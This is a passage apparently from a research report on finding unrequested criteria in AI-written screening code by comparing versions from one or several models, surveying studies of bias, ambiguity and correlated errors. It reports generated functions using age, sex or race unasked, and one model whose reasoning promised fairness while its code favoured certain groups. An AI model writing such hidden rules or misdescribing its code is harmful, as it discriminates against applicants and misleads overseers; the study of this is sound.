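Allamanis and Yin's last step would need to change, however. They use a language model to discard "spurious" differences, including any that arise because the description is ambiguous or doesn't cover the case. This makes sense for grading code, but in screening it would discard the bootcamp question. In their experiments, two programs that counted how often a word appeared, ignoring case, differed on Greek text because they converted "ΣΣ" to lower case differently. Allamanis and Yin note that this may not matter in a student exercise but could matter in software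 used in several countries. A similar difference could affect an applicant whose name or qualifications are in Greek.

### Twenty programs with the same mistake

No search can separate programs that all make the same mistake. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the task was to remove "repeating" connections from a list of connections between points. This could mean removing every copy of a connection that appears more than once, or all but the first. Given the list A–B, B–C, A–B, the first reading leaves only B–C, and the second leaves A–B and B–C.

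The task's worked example supported the first reading, but all twenty programs that Jia and colleagues sampled from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. The programs behaved identically on every test input, and all of them failed the worked example.

Incoherence is zero here because all the programs give the same outputs. If half the inputs contain a repeated connection, each program is wrong half the time, so $E$ is 50%. The programs are wrong on the same inputs and in the same way, so $B$ is also 50%, $D$ is zero, and $I = 100\% - 100\% + 0 = 0$. The inequality $I\le 2E$ still holds, but it only implies that the error is at least zero. Semantic entropy is also zero because there is only one group. Mu and colleagues' system would classify the description as clear and return one of the twenty wrong programs.

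The same thing could happen if an employer told an agent to remove repeat applications. Every filter might keep a person's first application, even though the employer wanted the newer one with the updated résumé.

In another case from Jia and colleagues, the task was to compute the surface area of a pyramid, but the description didn't specify whether "height" meant the vertical height or the height along the sloping side. The printed example required the second meaning. Again, all the sampled programs behaved alike and failed the example. A different system, which prompts the model to explain such failures, attributed the small discrepancy to rounding.

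Both ambiguities are visible in the text. When someone leaves out a condition altogether, the sampled programs are even more likely to agree on the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues' benchmark includes the instruction to "return the product of the digits", which they treat as ambiguous because the writer might have meant only the odd digits. For 3526, the product is 180 with all the digits and 15 with only the odd ones. Hardly any program would use only the odd digits without being told to, so sampling more programs would not reveal the omission.

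Checking the programs against the printed example exposes the first two mistakes. Jia and colleagues call the share of examples that a program gets right its *example consistency*, and their system SpecFix uses it together with semantic entropy. SpecFix looks for a group of programs that passes all the examples, and if there is none, it has the model correct a program until it passes. The model then compares the accepted and rejected programs and makes a small change to the description. In the first case it added the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", after which DeepSeek-V3 wrote correct programs every time.

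Jia and colleagues also tested the two measures separately, using GPT-4o on HumanEval tasks. Rewriting descriptions only to reduce disagreement improved the model's success rate by 0.9%, rewriting them only to fit the examples improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%. Evidently, many of the programs' errors didn't show up as disagreement.

An employer could supply the same kind of evidence by deciding a few cases by hand and giving them to the checker. Silva and Perera use printed examples in this way. Their system rejects any program that fails a printed example, but treats tests written by a model as evidence that may be wrong. The employer's cases have to include the difficult ones, because ten applicants with complete forms would not show how the filters handle a blank field.

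SpecFix's automatic rewriting is less suitable for screening. If several groups pass the examples, or there are no examples, the system picks the largest group and rewrites the description to match. For the five filters, it would add to the specification that bootcamps count, without asking the employer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a person needs to resolve some ambiguities.

### What repeated samples from one model can reveal

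Sampling one model repeatedly is a good way to find the points where its answers vary. The task about swapping cases and replacing vowels is a real example of the earlier calculation with $\theta = 0.9$, because nine in ten programs were wrong. Twenty samples would probably expose the disagreement, but most of the programs would be wrong, so a reviewer would have to read the disputed cases instead of counting votes.

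If twenty programs all agree, one can be 95% confident that the model would write something different less than 14% of the time. The model could still adopt a different reading once in ten attempts.

Voting among samples shows how much a model's mistakes vary. Jia and colleagues compared single programs with programs whose behaviour was the most common among twenty samples. Voting improved accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP by less than two percentage points for each of the three models they tested. He and colleagues got larger gains from choosing among eighteen samples on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of harder contest problems.

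One model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, appears in both studies. Choosing among samples eliminated about 13% of its failures on the contest problems, 5% on HumanEval and 1% on MBPP. The methods differed somewhat, but we would expect this pattern if slips in difficult calculations vary from sample to sample while misreadings of short descriptions recur. Writing filters involves little difficult calculation and a lot of interpretation, so it is probably closer to MBPP.

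Even on the contest problems, agreement was often misleading. He and colleagues sorted the eighteen programs for each problem into two groups by how similarly they behaved. With the small model GPT-4.1-nano, the larger group contained at least 60% of the programs on 489 of 511 problems, but the method solved only about 278. On at least 211 problems, therefore, a clear majority led to a wrong program. Programs in the same group didn't always behave identically, so this isn't a count of unanimous mistakes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when most programs share a misconception or the description is ambiguous.

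Adding samples brought diminishing returns. The same model solved 47.4% of the problems with one sample, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with eighteen. He and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt in eighteen ways, for example by reversing the order of its sentences or adding an irrelevant remark about ice cream. In repeated runs with three models, this was slightly less accurate than sampling the original prompt. Higher accuracy doesn't imply more variety, so the result doesn't show which approach would expose more hidden criteria. Some of the rewordings also added requirements, such as handling edge cases, so a filter written from one of them would not implement quite the same specification.

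Comparing filters from one model can expose a hidden criterion only if the model adds it inconsistently. If a model includes a career-gap rule in three filters out of fifty, those three will disagree with the rest about every otherwise qualified applicant with a long gap, and a reviewer will soon find the rule. A rule that appears in all fifty is a shared criterion, and more samples from that model will not expose it.

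## Criteria nobody asked for in generated decision code, 2023–2026

Research on social bias offers the best evidence on whether models write the same unrequested rule into every version. Since 2023, several groups have asked models to write functions for hiring, lending, medical and similar decisions, then counted how many depend on a *protected attribute*, meaning a trait such as age, sex or race that should not affect the outcome.

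### The employability function

The earliest well-known example is GPT-4's employability function, which favored ages 30 to 50. In their prompts, Huang and colleagues listed the columns of a public dataset, including age, and told the model it could use any of them, but they didn't ask for an age range.

Huang and colleagues put together 334 such requests about income, employment and health insurance, and gave each request five times to each of five models. Their test of changing one attribute at a time has a formal definition. If $a$ is the protected attribute and $x$ stands for the rest of the record, a function $f$ is biased on $a$ when, for some $x$ and some two values of $a$,

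$$f(x,a_1)\neq f(x,a_2).$$

Later studies use much the same definition. What a test of this kind detects depends on the values it tries. Huang and colleagues took their test values from the generated functions, and the test missed 12 of 153 biases in one model's functions. One reason was that the list contained no age above 65, so a rule that applied only to older people had no effect on the test results. With more values, the test caught all the biases but took about 70 times as long to run.

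Under this definition, if only one of two filters uses an attribute, there is always a record on which they disagree, though that record may not match any real applicant. Suppose filter A changes its decision when only the applicant's age changes, and filter B does not. B makes the same decision for both ages and A makes two different ones, so they must disagree about one of the two records. If both filters use age, they may or may not disagree. For example, a filter that accepts people aged 30 to 50 and one that accepts people aged 25 to 45 disagree about a 48-year-old, but both reject a 60-year-old.

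### One run or all five

Huang and colleagues ran every request five times, so their results show how often a model repeats its own criteria. The table gives the percentage of requests for which GPT-4-turbo wrote a biased function. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Attribute | In a single run | In at least one of five | In all five | In some but not all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
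| Age | 52% | 84% | 18% | 66% |
| Gender | 34% | 75% | 7% | 67% |
| Education | 33% | 60% | 7% | 53% |
| Region | 31% | 52% | 7% | 45% |
| Race | 2% | 8% | 0.3% | 7% |

In nearly four in five of the requests where GPT-4-turbo used age in any of its five functions, at least one of the other functions did not use it. Comparing the five functions on suitable test records would expose the age criterion in those cases. This suggests that comparison can help even people who can sample only one model.

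The 18% in the "all five" column is more worrying than it looks, because if every request had the same 52% chance of producing an age rule, all five functions would contain one for only 4% of requests. Some requests therefore lead GPT-4-turbo to use age nearly every time. This is the variation in $\theta$ that Eckhardt and Lee described, with requests in place of inputs.

An employer may want some of these criteria. Huang and colleagues treat education as a protected attribute, so a function that requires a degree for a teaching job counts as biased.

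### Four models and 343 tasks

Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Unveiled*, built SocialBias-Bench, a benchmark that separates relevant attributes from protected ones. Its 343 tasks cover social benefits, university places and awards, staff development, health programmes, licences, hobbies and occupations. In each task, the model receives the outline of a "Person" record and has to write the condition for selecting people. The record includes relevant attributes, such as degree subject, and seven demographic ones. When the task was to select people suited to journalism, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a function that accepted journalism graduates unless they were transgender.

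*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) extended the study. Four models each wrote five functions per task, or 1,715 per model, and a test program changed one demographic attribute at a time. The table gives the percentage of working functions that were biased on each attribute.

| Attribute | GPT-3.5-turbo | codechat-bison | CodeLlama-70B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
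| Age | 31.3 | 21.8 | 10.5 | 14.7 |
| Employment status | 33.2 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 22.7 |
| Education | 34.6 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 17.8 |
| Marital status | 17.6 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| Gender | 20.9 | 14.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Religion | 16.4 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Race | 19.4 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| Any of these | 60.6 | 40.1 | 28.3 | 36.3 |

All four models used all seven attributes at least occasionally, but no model used any one attribute in much more than a third of its functions. A pool with one version from each model would therefore often include a version that didn't use a given attribute.

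How often comparing two models reveals an attribute nobody asked for depends on whether both models use it for the same tasks, which these percentages don't show. GPT-3.5-turbo used employment status in 33% of its functions and Claude 3 Haiku in 23%. Given one function from each model for every task, both might use it for 23% of the tasks or for none. The comparison would miss every use by Claude 3 Haiku if GPT-3.5-turbo also used employment status for those tasks, and would catch every use if the two models never used it for the same task.

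### Hiring, admission and treatment

In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models write functions that score people for 540 occupations, 320 university subjects and 95 medical treatments. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* to find out whether models write less biased code if they reason in writing first. They tested nine openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their checker searched the code for rules that give demographic groups different scores, without running the functions.

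Without reasoning, an average of 64% of the functions contained such a rule. The share was 42% for hiring, 64% for university admission and 81% for medical treatment. With reasoning, the overall average fell to 40%. The models differed widely. Without reasoning, 31% of DeepSeek-Coder-7B's hiring functions were biased, compared with 79% of CodeLlama-7B's. Across the three kinds of task, reasoning reduced Qwen3-32B's rate from 56% to 7% but raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's from 60% to 64%.

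Part of the improvement may reflect worse code, because a checker that searches for biased rules finds none in a function the model left unfinished. The three models whose bias fell most also had the largest drops in code quality, as scored by a tool that checks for errors and poor style. Llama2-13B's bias rate fell from 80% to 18%, but its quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.27.

The written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to the code. In one case, a model wrote that it should be careful not to disadvantage certain groups, but its function gave an extra point to applicants who were male or whose race was recorded as "minority" or "underrepresented". Another version might lack this rule, so comparing the functions could reveal it when reading the reasoning would not.

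### Criteria that the prompt invites

Du and colleagues come close to asking for the criterion in their tasks. They first give the model an example that scores a candidate on every attribute in a list of harmless ones. The list for the function the model has to write includes attributes such as gender and race, so a model that follows the example will score those too. SocialBias-Bench is less direct, but it also gives the model the protected attributes.

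In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o for functions that judge credit risk from nine attributes. When the prompt told it to use all nine, 62% of the functions were biased on sex and 83% depended on the applicant's housing. When the prompt told it to choose only the attributes it considered essential, those shares fell to 21% and 3%.

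Real applicant files may well contain columns for age or sex, so it is fair to include them in a test. But when the specification includes an instruction to use everything, frequent use of these columns is weak evidence of hidden criteria, because the instruction covers them.

### The same task for GPT-4o and Gemini

Chen and colleagues also give the clearest comparison between models. They had GPT-4o and an unspecified version of Gemini each write 100 functions for each of three tasks: judging credit risk, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Both models got the prompt that let them choose the attributes. A function counted as biased only if changing the protected attribute altered the result for more than 10% of the people in the dataset.

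Because the two models worked on the same tasks, multiplying their rates gives the chance that two randomly chosen functions, one from each model, share a bias. For sex in the income task, this is $0.78\times0.84$, or 66%.

| Task and attribute | GPT-4o | Gemini | Both functions biased | Only one biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: age | 99% | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Income: marital status | 93% | 93% | 86% | 13% |
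| Income: sex | 78% | 84% | 66% | 31% |
| Income: race | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reoffending: age | 82% | 75% | 62% | 34% |
| Reoffending: sex | 74% | 69% | 51% | 41% |
| Reoffending: race | 7% | 20% | 1% | 24% |
| Credit risk: sex | 21% | 32% | 7% | 40% |

Two models from different companies used nearly the same attributes at nearly the same rates. In pools of ten functions for the income task, five from each model, all ten would depend on age in 95% of pools and on marital status in 48%.

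Comparison works much better for the rarer criteria. When a function from one model used race to predict reoffending, a function from the other usually did not, so the rule would show up as a disagreement between them.

Not all of this should count as hidden criteria. Age and marital status help predict income, and Chen and colleagues asked for a prediction, not a decision about who deserves something. An employer who asks for applicants with three years of experience has given no comparable reason to use marital status. Because of the 10% threshold, a rate of zero for race doesn't prove that no function used race.

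### Which groups the functions favour

Functions that use the same attribute may still disagree if they favour different groups. Rabbi and colleagues studied this *bias direction* by counting how often each model's biased functions referred to each group. For race, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured Black people, codechat-bison favoured White people, CodeLlama-70B favoured Asian people, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured Hispanic and Asian people. Rabbi and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' training, because every model was given the same tasks.

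Because these models' preferences differ so much, a pool of them would produce many disagreements about race. But some counts are small. Claude 3 Haiku's 4.3% rate corresponds to about 74 functions across seven kinds of task.

Du and colleagues tested eleven models and found more agreement among them. Most favoured university applicants whose parents had a high income or a PhD, and most gave female and Black patients priority for medical treatment. If every version of a filter gives extra points for rich parents, comparing them may reveal only that the number of points differs. A reviewer who saw only the names of accepted and rejected applicants might miss that difference too.

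The two findings about race are hard to reconcile because the models, tasks and measures all differ. It is safer to conclude that models are sometimes biased in the same direction than to assume that their biases will cancel out.

Most of these results also come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the direction of a bias can change in later ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) had models judge résumés directly, without writing code. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, while every later model showed no gap or favoured Black-sounding names. A version of GPT-3.5-turbo favoured Black people in the SocialBias-Bench functions, so a model's direct judgments may not even predict the direction of bias in the code it writes. None of the code studies tested a leading coding agent from 2026, so they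 would need to be repeated before their rates could be applied to current filters.

### What temperature changes

Lowering the temperature can make a model's code more or less biased, depending on the model. When Rabbi and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, the share of biased functions rose from 28% to 65% for CodeLlama-70B and from 61% to 69% for GPT-3.5-turbo, but fell from 40% to 19% for Codechat-bison. Claude 3 Haiku's share was highest at a temperature of 0.8.

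Comparison is harder with CodeLlama-70B because its most likely code often contains the criterion, so a pool sampled at low temperature may have few versions without it. This is another reason to sample at a higher temperature, besides the higher detection rates that Valentin and colleagues measured.

Sun and colleagues found smaller effects. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 reduced the bias rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 51% to 43% and barely changed that of Qwen3-8B. Moving the protected attributes from the start of the list to the end reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 50% to 44% but did not help Qwen3-8B.

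### What prompts and tools change

Huang and colleagues worded the same requests to GPT-3.5-turbo in five ways, and no wording came close to removing gender or age as a criterion in the functions it wrote. Depending on the wording, 26% to 45% of the functions were biased on gender and 22% to 33% on age.

Chen and colleagues tried a bigger change, first asking GPT-4o which attributes it would need for the task and only then showing it the dataset's columns. This reduced the share of functions biased on sex from 21% to 1% in the credit task, but raised the share biased on race from 7% to 80% in the reoffending task. If a reviewer compared one reoffending function from each prompt, exactly one of the two would be biased on race in about 76% of pairs.

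Giving GPT-4o access to web search had a similar effect on some criteria. For the income task, the share of functions biased on marital status fell from 93% to 22%. If one GPT-4o function were written with search and another without it, exactly one of the two would be biased on marital status in about 74% of pairs. For pairs from GPT-4o and Gemini, the figure was 13%. In this case, comparing GPT-4o with and without search would expose the criterion far more often than comparing GPT-4o with Gemini.

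Neither the two-step prompt nor web search would have exposed the use of age to predict income. The share biased on age was 99% originally, 93% with the two-step prompt and 100% with web search.

Asking for fairness in general terms can increase bias. When Rabbi and colleagues told models to think step by step and consider the condition carefully "to ensure fairness", GPT-3.5-turbo's bias rate rose from 61% to 73% and codechat-bison's from 40% to 56%, while CodeLlama-70B's fell slightly. Naming the protected attributes was more effective. In Huang and colleagues' study, it reduced GPT-4's overall bias rate from 60% to 36%, although the rate for Google's PaLM 2 rose. When Chen and colleagues explained what a protected attribute is and named the one they were about to test, none of GPT-4o's functions exceeded the 10% threshold.

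That result is impressive, but it helps only with criteria that someone has already thought of. An employer could tell every agent to ignore sex and still get five filters that reject applicants with career gaps.

Rabbi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo acting as a lone developer with a chain of GPT-3.5-turbo agents that wrote requirements and a design before any code. The chain reduced the bias rate from 36% to 24%, but telling every agent in it to consider fairness raised the rate to 31%. Each figure comes from a single function per task, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. If several filters started from one such requirements document, they would share any hidden criterion in it.

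### Postcodes and career gaps

A *proxy* is an attribute that stands in for another. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that uses postcode in place of race. The attribute-change test cannot detect this if it changes only race, because the postcode, and therefore the decision, stays the same. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) recommends inspecting the program's code for an intermediate calculation that predicts race and affects the decision. A postcode is not always a proxy for race, since a bank might select postcodes that are not associated with race.

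Comparing versions can expose a postcode rule that nobody suspected, unless every filter applies it.

Little is known about how often generated code contains such proxies. Huang and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on location. They found that 8% to 31% of functions, varying by model, depended on the person's region, which meant a city in their employment data. Chen and colleagues also tested region in the income task, where it meant the person's native country, and found no function that exceeded their threshold.

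Employment status is the closest substitute for career gaps, because a function that rejects unemployed people penalises an applicant's current gap. All four models in Rabbi and colleagues' study used it, in 10% to 33% of their functions. It was also the hardest criterion to remove. After Ling and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-turbo the failed tests and asked for corrections three times, 7.7% of its functions still depended on employment status, while no other attribute affected more than 1.4%.

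Rabbi and colleagues then tried a repair system that doesn't need tests. An agent reads the task and marks as forbidden every attribute the task doesn't require, and a reviewer checks the code against that list. After three rounds, the share of functions biased on age had fallen from 28% to 3.5%, but the share biased on employment status had fallen only from 22% to 17%. Rabbi and colleagues explain that employment and income are related in real life, so the reviewer tends to accept an employment condition for the same reason the developer wrote it. Some of the remaining uses may also be legitimate, because the benchmark lists "employee status" as relevant to its 51 social-benefit tasks.

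If their explanation is right, a model asked to review a filter may also accept a career-gap rule that another model wrote. A model can miss even obvious rules when it reviews code. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo its own biased functions to check, it recognised only 19% of those biased on age and 39% of those biased on gender.

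## Whether different models make the same mistakes, 2024–2026

GPT-4o and Gemini used almost the same attributes when they wrote functions to predict income, but two models and one task are a small sample. Other researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of models. Most used test questions with known answers, which make it easy to see when two models get the same question wrong.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

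Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

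Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. They agreed 60% of the time on average. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, and random picks would agree 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face, but the models averaged 42.3%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have at random.

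On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Models with different names may not be independent, like the two compilers that probably shared a back end.

On Hugging Face, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often when they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often when they had the same base architecture. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate agreed with others about 5 points more often. The most accurate models therefore tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

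Guessing may be too low a standard, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that nearly every model chooses certain wrong options, and uses the other models' answers to estimate how much agreement to expect on each question. Such options could partly explain the effect of accuracy, because a good model's remaining mistakes are probably on questions with a tempting wrong answer. The correction matters for working out why models agree, but a tempting misreading is just as hard to find by comparing models as one that comes from shared training.

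Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to screening. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated a quarter of the 1,800 combinations by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because if a person rated a résumé too harshly, every model that rated it fairly would appear to make the same error.

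They also simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a model ranks highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and good models should agree on rejecting those. But if the 20 models were versions in a pool, comparing them would not flag any of these applicants, because all 20 rejected them.

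### How often a second model is right

The leaderboard results show which wrong answers two models choose. A filter has only one possible wrong answer for each item, so it is more useful to know how often a second version is right where the first is wrong.

The *φ correlation* (phi) measures how far two versions' errors overlap. If the versions have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and are both wrong with probability $p_{12}$, then

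$$\varphi=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

The correlation $\varphi$ between two versions' failures is 1 if they fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 if their failures overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less than that. When both versions have the same error rate $p$, the second is right on a share $(1-p)(1-\varphi)$ of the first one's mistakes. For filters, this is the share of the first one's mistakes that comparing the two reveals.

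*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated between models acting as judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers, so, like a filter, it could be wrong in only one way. On the benchmark RewardBench, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model (which anyone can download). The leading models were also more accurate than the open-weight models on this benchmark. On a second dataset, the leading models were only slightly more accurate, and the Gemini judges' errors were hardly more correlated than those of the open-weight judges.

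In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) compared switching models with asking the same model again. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated samples from one model and 0.42 across six models of similar accuracy. The correlation between models was higher, at 0.59, on a set of mathematics problems. In a pool of 15 models, those from the same company were only slightly more alike than the rest.

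The next table treats the published correlations as φ and assumes that every version is wrong on 10% of records.

| Pair of versions | Correlation | First version's mistakes that the second reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 90% |
| Leading model and open-weight model | 0.07 | 84% |
| Two leading models, or two models of similar accuracy | 0.42 | 52% |
| Two samples from one model | 0.80 | 18% |

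Switching models therefore reveals nearly three times as many mistakes as sampling the same model again. Adding a weaker model may reveal even more, but if it makes more mistakes than the table assumes, the reviewer will also have more disagreements to read.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It reports that 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for human forecasters. Correlated forecasting errors are weaker evidence about filters, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

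### When every model is wrong

Comparing filters can miss errors even when the correlations between pairs are low. Suppose three filters, X, Y and Z, each make the wrong decision on two of four records. In one pool, X is wrong on records 1 and 2, Y on 1 and 3, and Z on 2 and 3. In another, X and Y make the same mistakes, but Z is wrong on records 1 and 4. Each pair shares exactly one error in either pool, so φ is zero for every pair. Comparing the filters flags every error in the first pool but misses record 1 in the second, because all three get it wrong.

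Josef Chen applies this mathematical fact to language models. When 67 models attempted 330 mathematics problems, all failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that this would happen on only about 2%. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 hard programming problems.

These percentages come from very few problems, and Chen's paper is a preprint from a company. Failed programs can also give different wrong outputs, which a comparison would detect. When every model misses a question, the question or its answer key may be flawed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists this, shared training and shared misconceptions as possible explanations for six of 46 science questions that all four of its models got wrong.

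The format of the questions strongly affects how often all the models fail on the same one. In Chen's study, each of 79 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to answer the same questions without seeing the options, all of them failed on ten. When dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one will probably pick the right option by luck. A filter also has only two possible outputs, but luck is less likely to help because the filter applies a fixed rule instead of guessing about each applicant.

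Comparing models' answers can find most errors even when voting works badly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine-tenths of those the vote got wrong. A reviewer who examined every disagreement would have had a chance to find those right answers.

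### The popularity trap

Two 2025 studies of generated programs reached opposite conclusions about consensus. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) tested ten models with about 7 to 16 billion parameters on repairing faulty functions (HumanEval-Java and Defects4J) and writing new programs (LiveCodeBench). Each model wrote ten candidates per problem. The researchers then tried several ways of choosing ten of the 100 candidates and counted a problem as solved if at least one of the ten passed the tests.

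| How the ten candidates were chosen | HumanEval-Java (164 problems) | Defects4J (525) | LiveCodeBench (454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to all the others | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| Least similar to all the others | 109 | 129 | 107 |
| One from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| As different from one another as possible | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| Perfect choice | 141 | 205 | 185 |

Choosing the most typical programs gave the worst results on two of the three benchmarks and a near tie on LiveCodeBench. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the *popularity trap* because models often produce similar programs that are wrong. The selection method exaggerates the effect, though, because the ten most similar candidates may be near-copies that offer little more than one chance of success, while taking one from each model gives ten different attempts. The table also compares only the text of the programs,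 and programs that look alike can behave differently.

*Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (Mahmud, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from consensus. Its system takes programs from several models, scores how similar their structure is, and uses a tool to search for inputs on which two programs give different outputs. It then picks the program with the highest total similarity to the others. This solved 90.2% of HumanEval, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4o, the best single model. On LiveCodeBench it solved 50.2%, compared with 43.4%.

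Mahmud and colleagues assume that models do not make identical mistakes, so correct programs resemble one another and wrong ones do not. Choosing a program by consensus can then work even when most programs are wrong. If four of ten are correct and the other six all fail in different ways, the four form the largest group. But if five of those six share the same mistake, they form the largest group, and choosing by consensus gives a wrong program.

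HumanEval is a favourable case because strong models solve most of its problems, so correct programs are common. The best model in the other study repaired only 112 of the 525 bugs in Defects4J, so correct programs were much rarer in its pool. The two findings are compatible, although the studies also differ in how many programs they select and how they measure similarity.

Filters that are wrong about the same record all give the same wrong answer, so the assumption that they make different mistakes can't hold for any single record. An outvoted filter may be the only correct one, as filter F was, so a reviewer looking for hidden criteria should give unusual filters at least as much attention as typical ones.

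### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. This is the closest test of whether separate agents make the same programming mistakes. Each agent received the same materials as the students, including the function for comparing numbers, and short instructions on what to deliver. The instructions did not suggest an algorithm.

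Five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) ran 23 models between them, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted, and 48 did. Of the others, 12 configurations failed to deliver the required program, 5 programs crashed, and 4 gave wrong outputs.

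Ron and colleagues ran the 48 versions on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, compared with 6 of the students' 27 versions. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

One very poor version makes this excess of 3.7 times smaller than the roughly tenfold excess in 1986. That version failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, which raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. The published counts imply that without it, about 31 joint failures would be expected by chance and the observed number would still be 429, an excess of about 14 times.

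### Identical failures across agents and languages

Ron and colleagues calculated φ for every pair of versions in which both had failed at least once. The published counts imply that 16 versions failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, and that two more failed on those 419 and on others. The 16 were eight Rust, four Python and four Pascal programs, and they came from more than one agent system.

| Pairs in which both versions failed at least once | Number of pairs | Identical failures (φ = 1) | φ of zero or less |
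|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 52 | 65% | 12% |
| Different agents | 158 | 55% | 32% |
| Same language | 64 | 63% | 25% |
| Different languages | 146 | 55% | 27% |

Changing the agent helped somewhat, but changing the language made little difference. Many of these pairs contain the same few versions, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Most agents also ran only their own company's models, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the agent software and the model.

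φ also leaves out the best pairs for comparison. It has no value if either version never fails, which excludes 918 of the 1,128 possible pairs. Yet a version that never fails would reveal every failure of its partner. None of Codex's 11 admitted versions failed, so adding any one of them to a pool would have exposed every failure in the experiment. Nobody could have known that in advance.

### The circle and the angle

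Most of the shared failures came from a geometry mistake in two of the conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many versions calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three.

The two circles are the same for some triangles but can differ greatly for a flat one. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

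Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition is hard, but it doesn't seem ambiguous, since points either fit inside a circle or they don't. The agents used a familiar formula that works for many triangles but not all. A filter could use a similar shortcut, counting experience from the start of an applicant's first job to the end of the last one. Several models might well make this mistake, which overstates the experience of anyone with gaps between jobs.

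The specification allows two approaches in the conditions about angles. A program must decide whether the angle formed by three points differs from a straight line by more than a small amount ε. It can measure the inside angle and compare it with π − ε, or measure the outside angle and compare it with π + ε. These methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the comparison function treats two numbers as equal if their difference is tiny relative to their size, so the tolerance is slightly larger for π + ε, and the two methods give different results in very close cases.

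The reference program used the inside angle. The failing versions by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outside angle, so they were counted as wrong although their reading was reasonable. Comparison exposed this ambiguity only because the agents did not all measure the angle the same way.

### What voting gained

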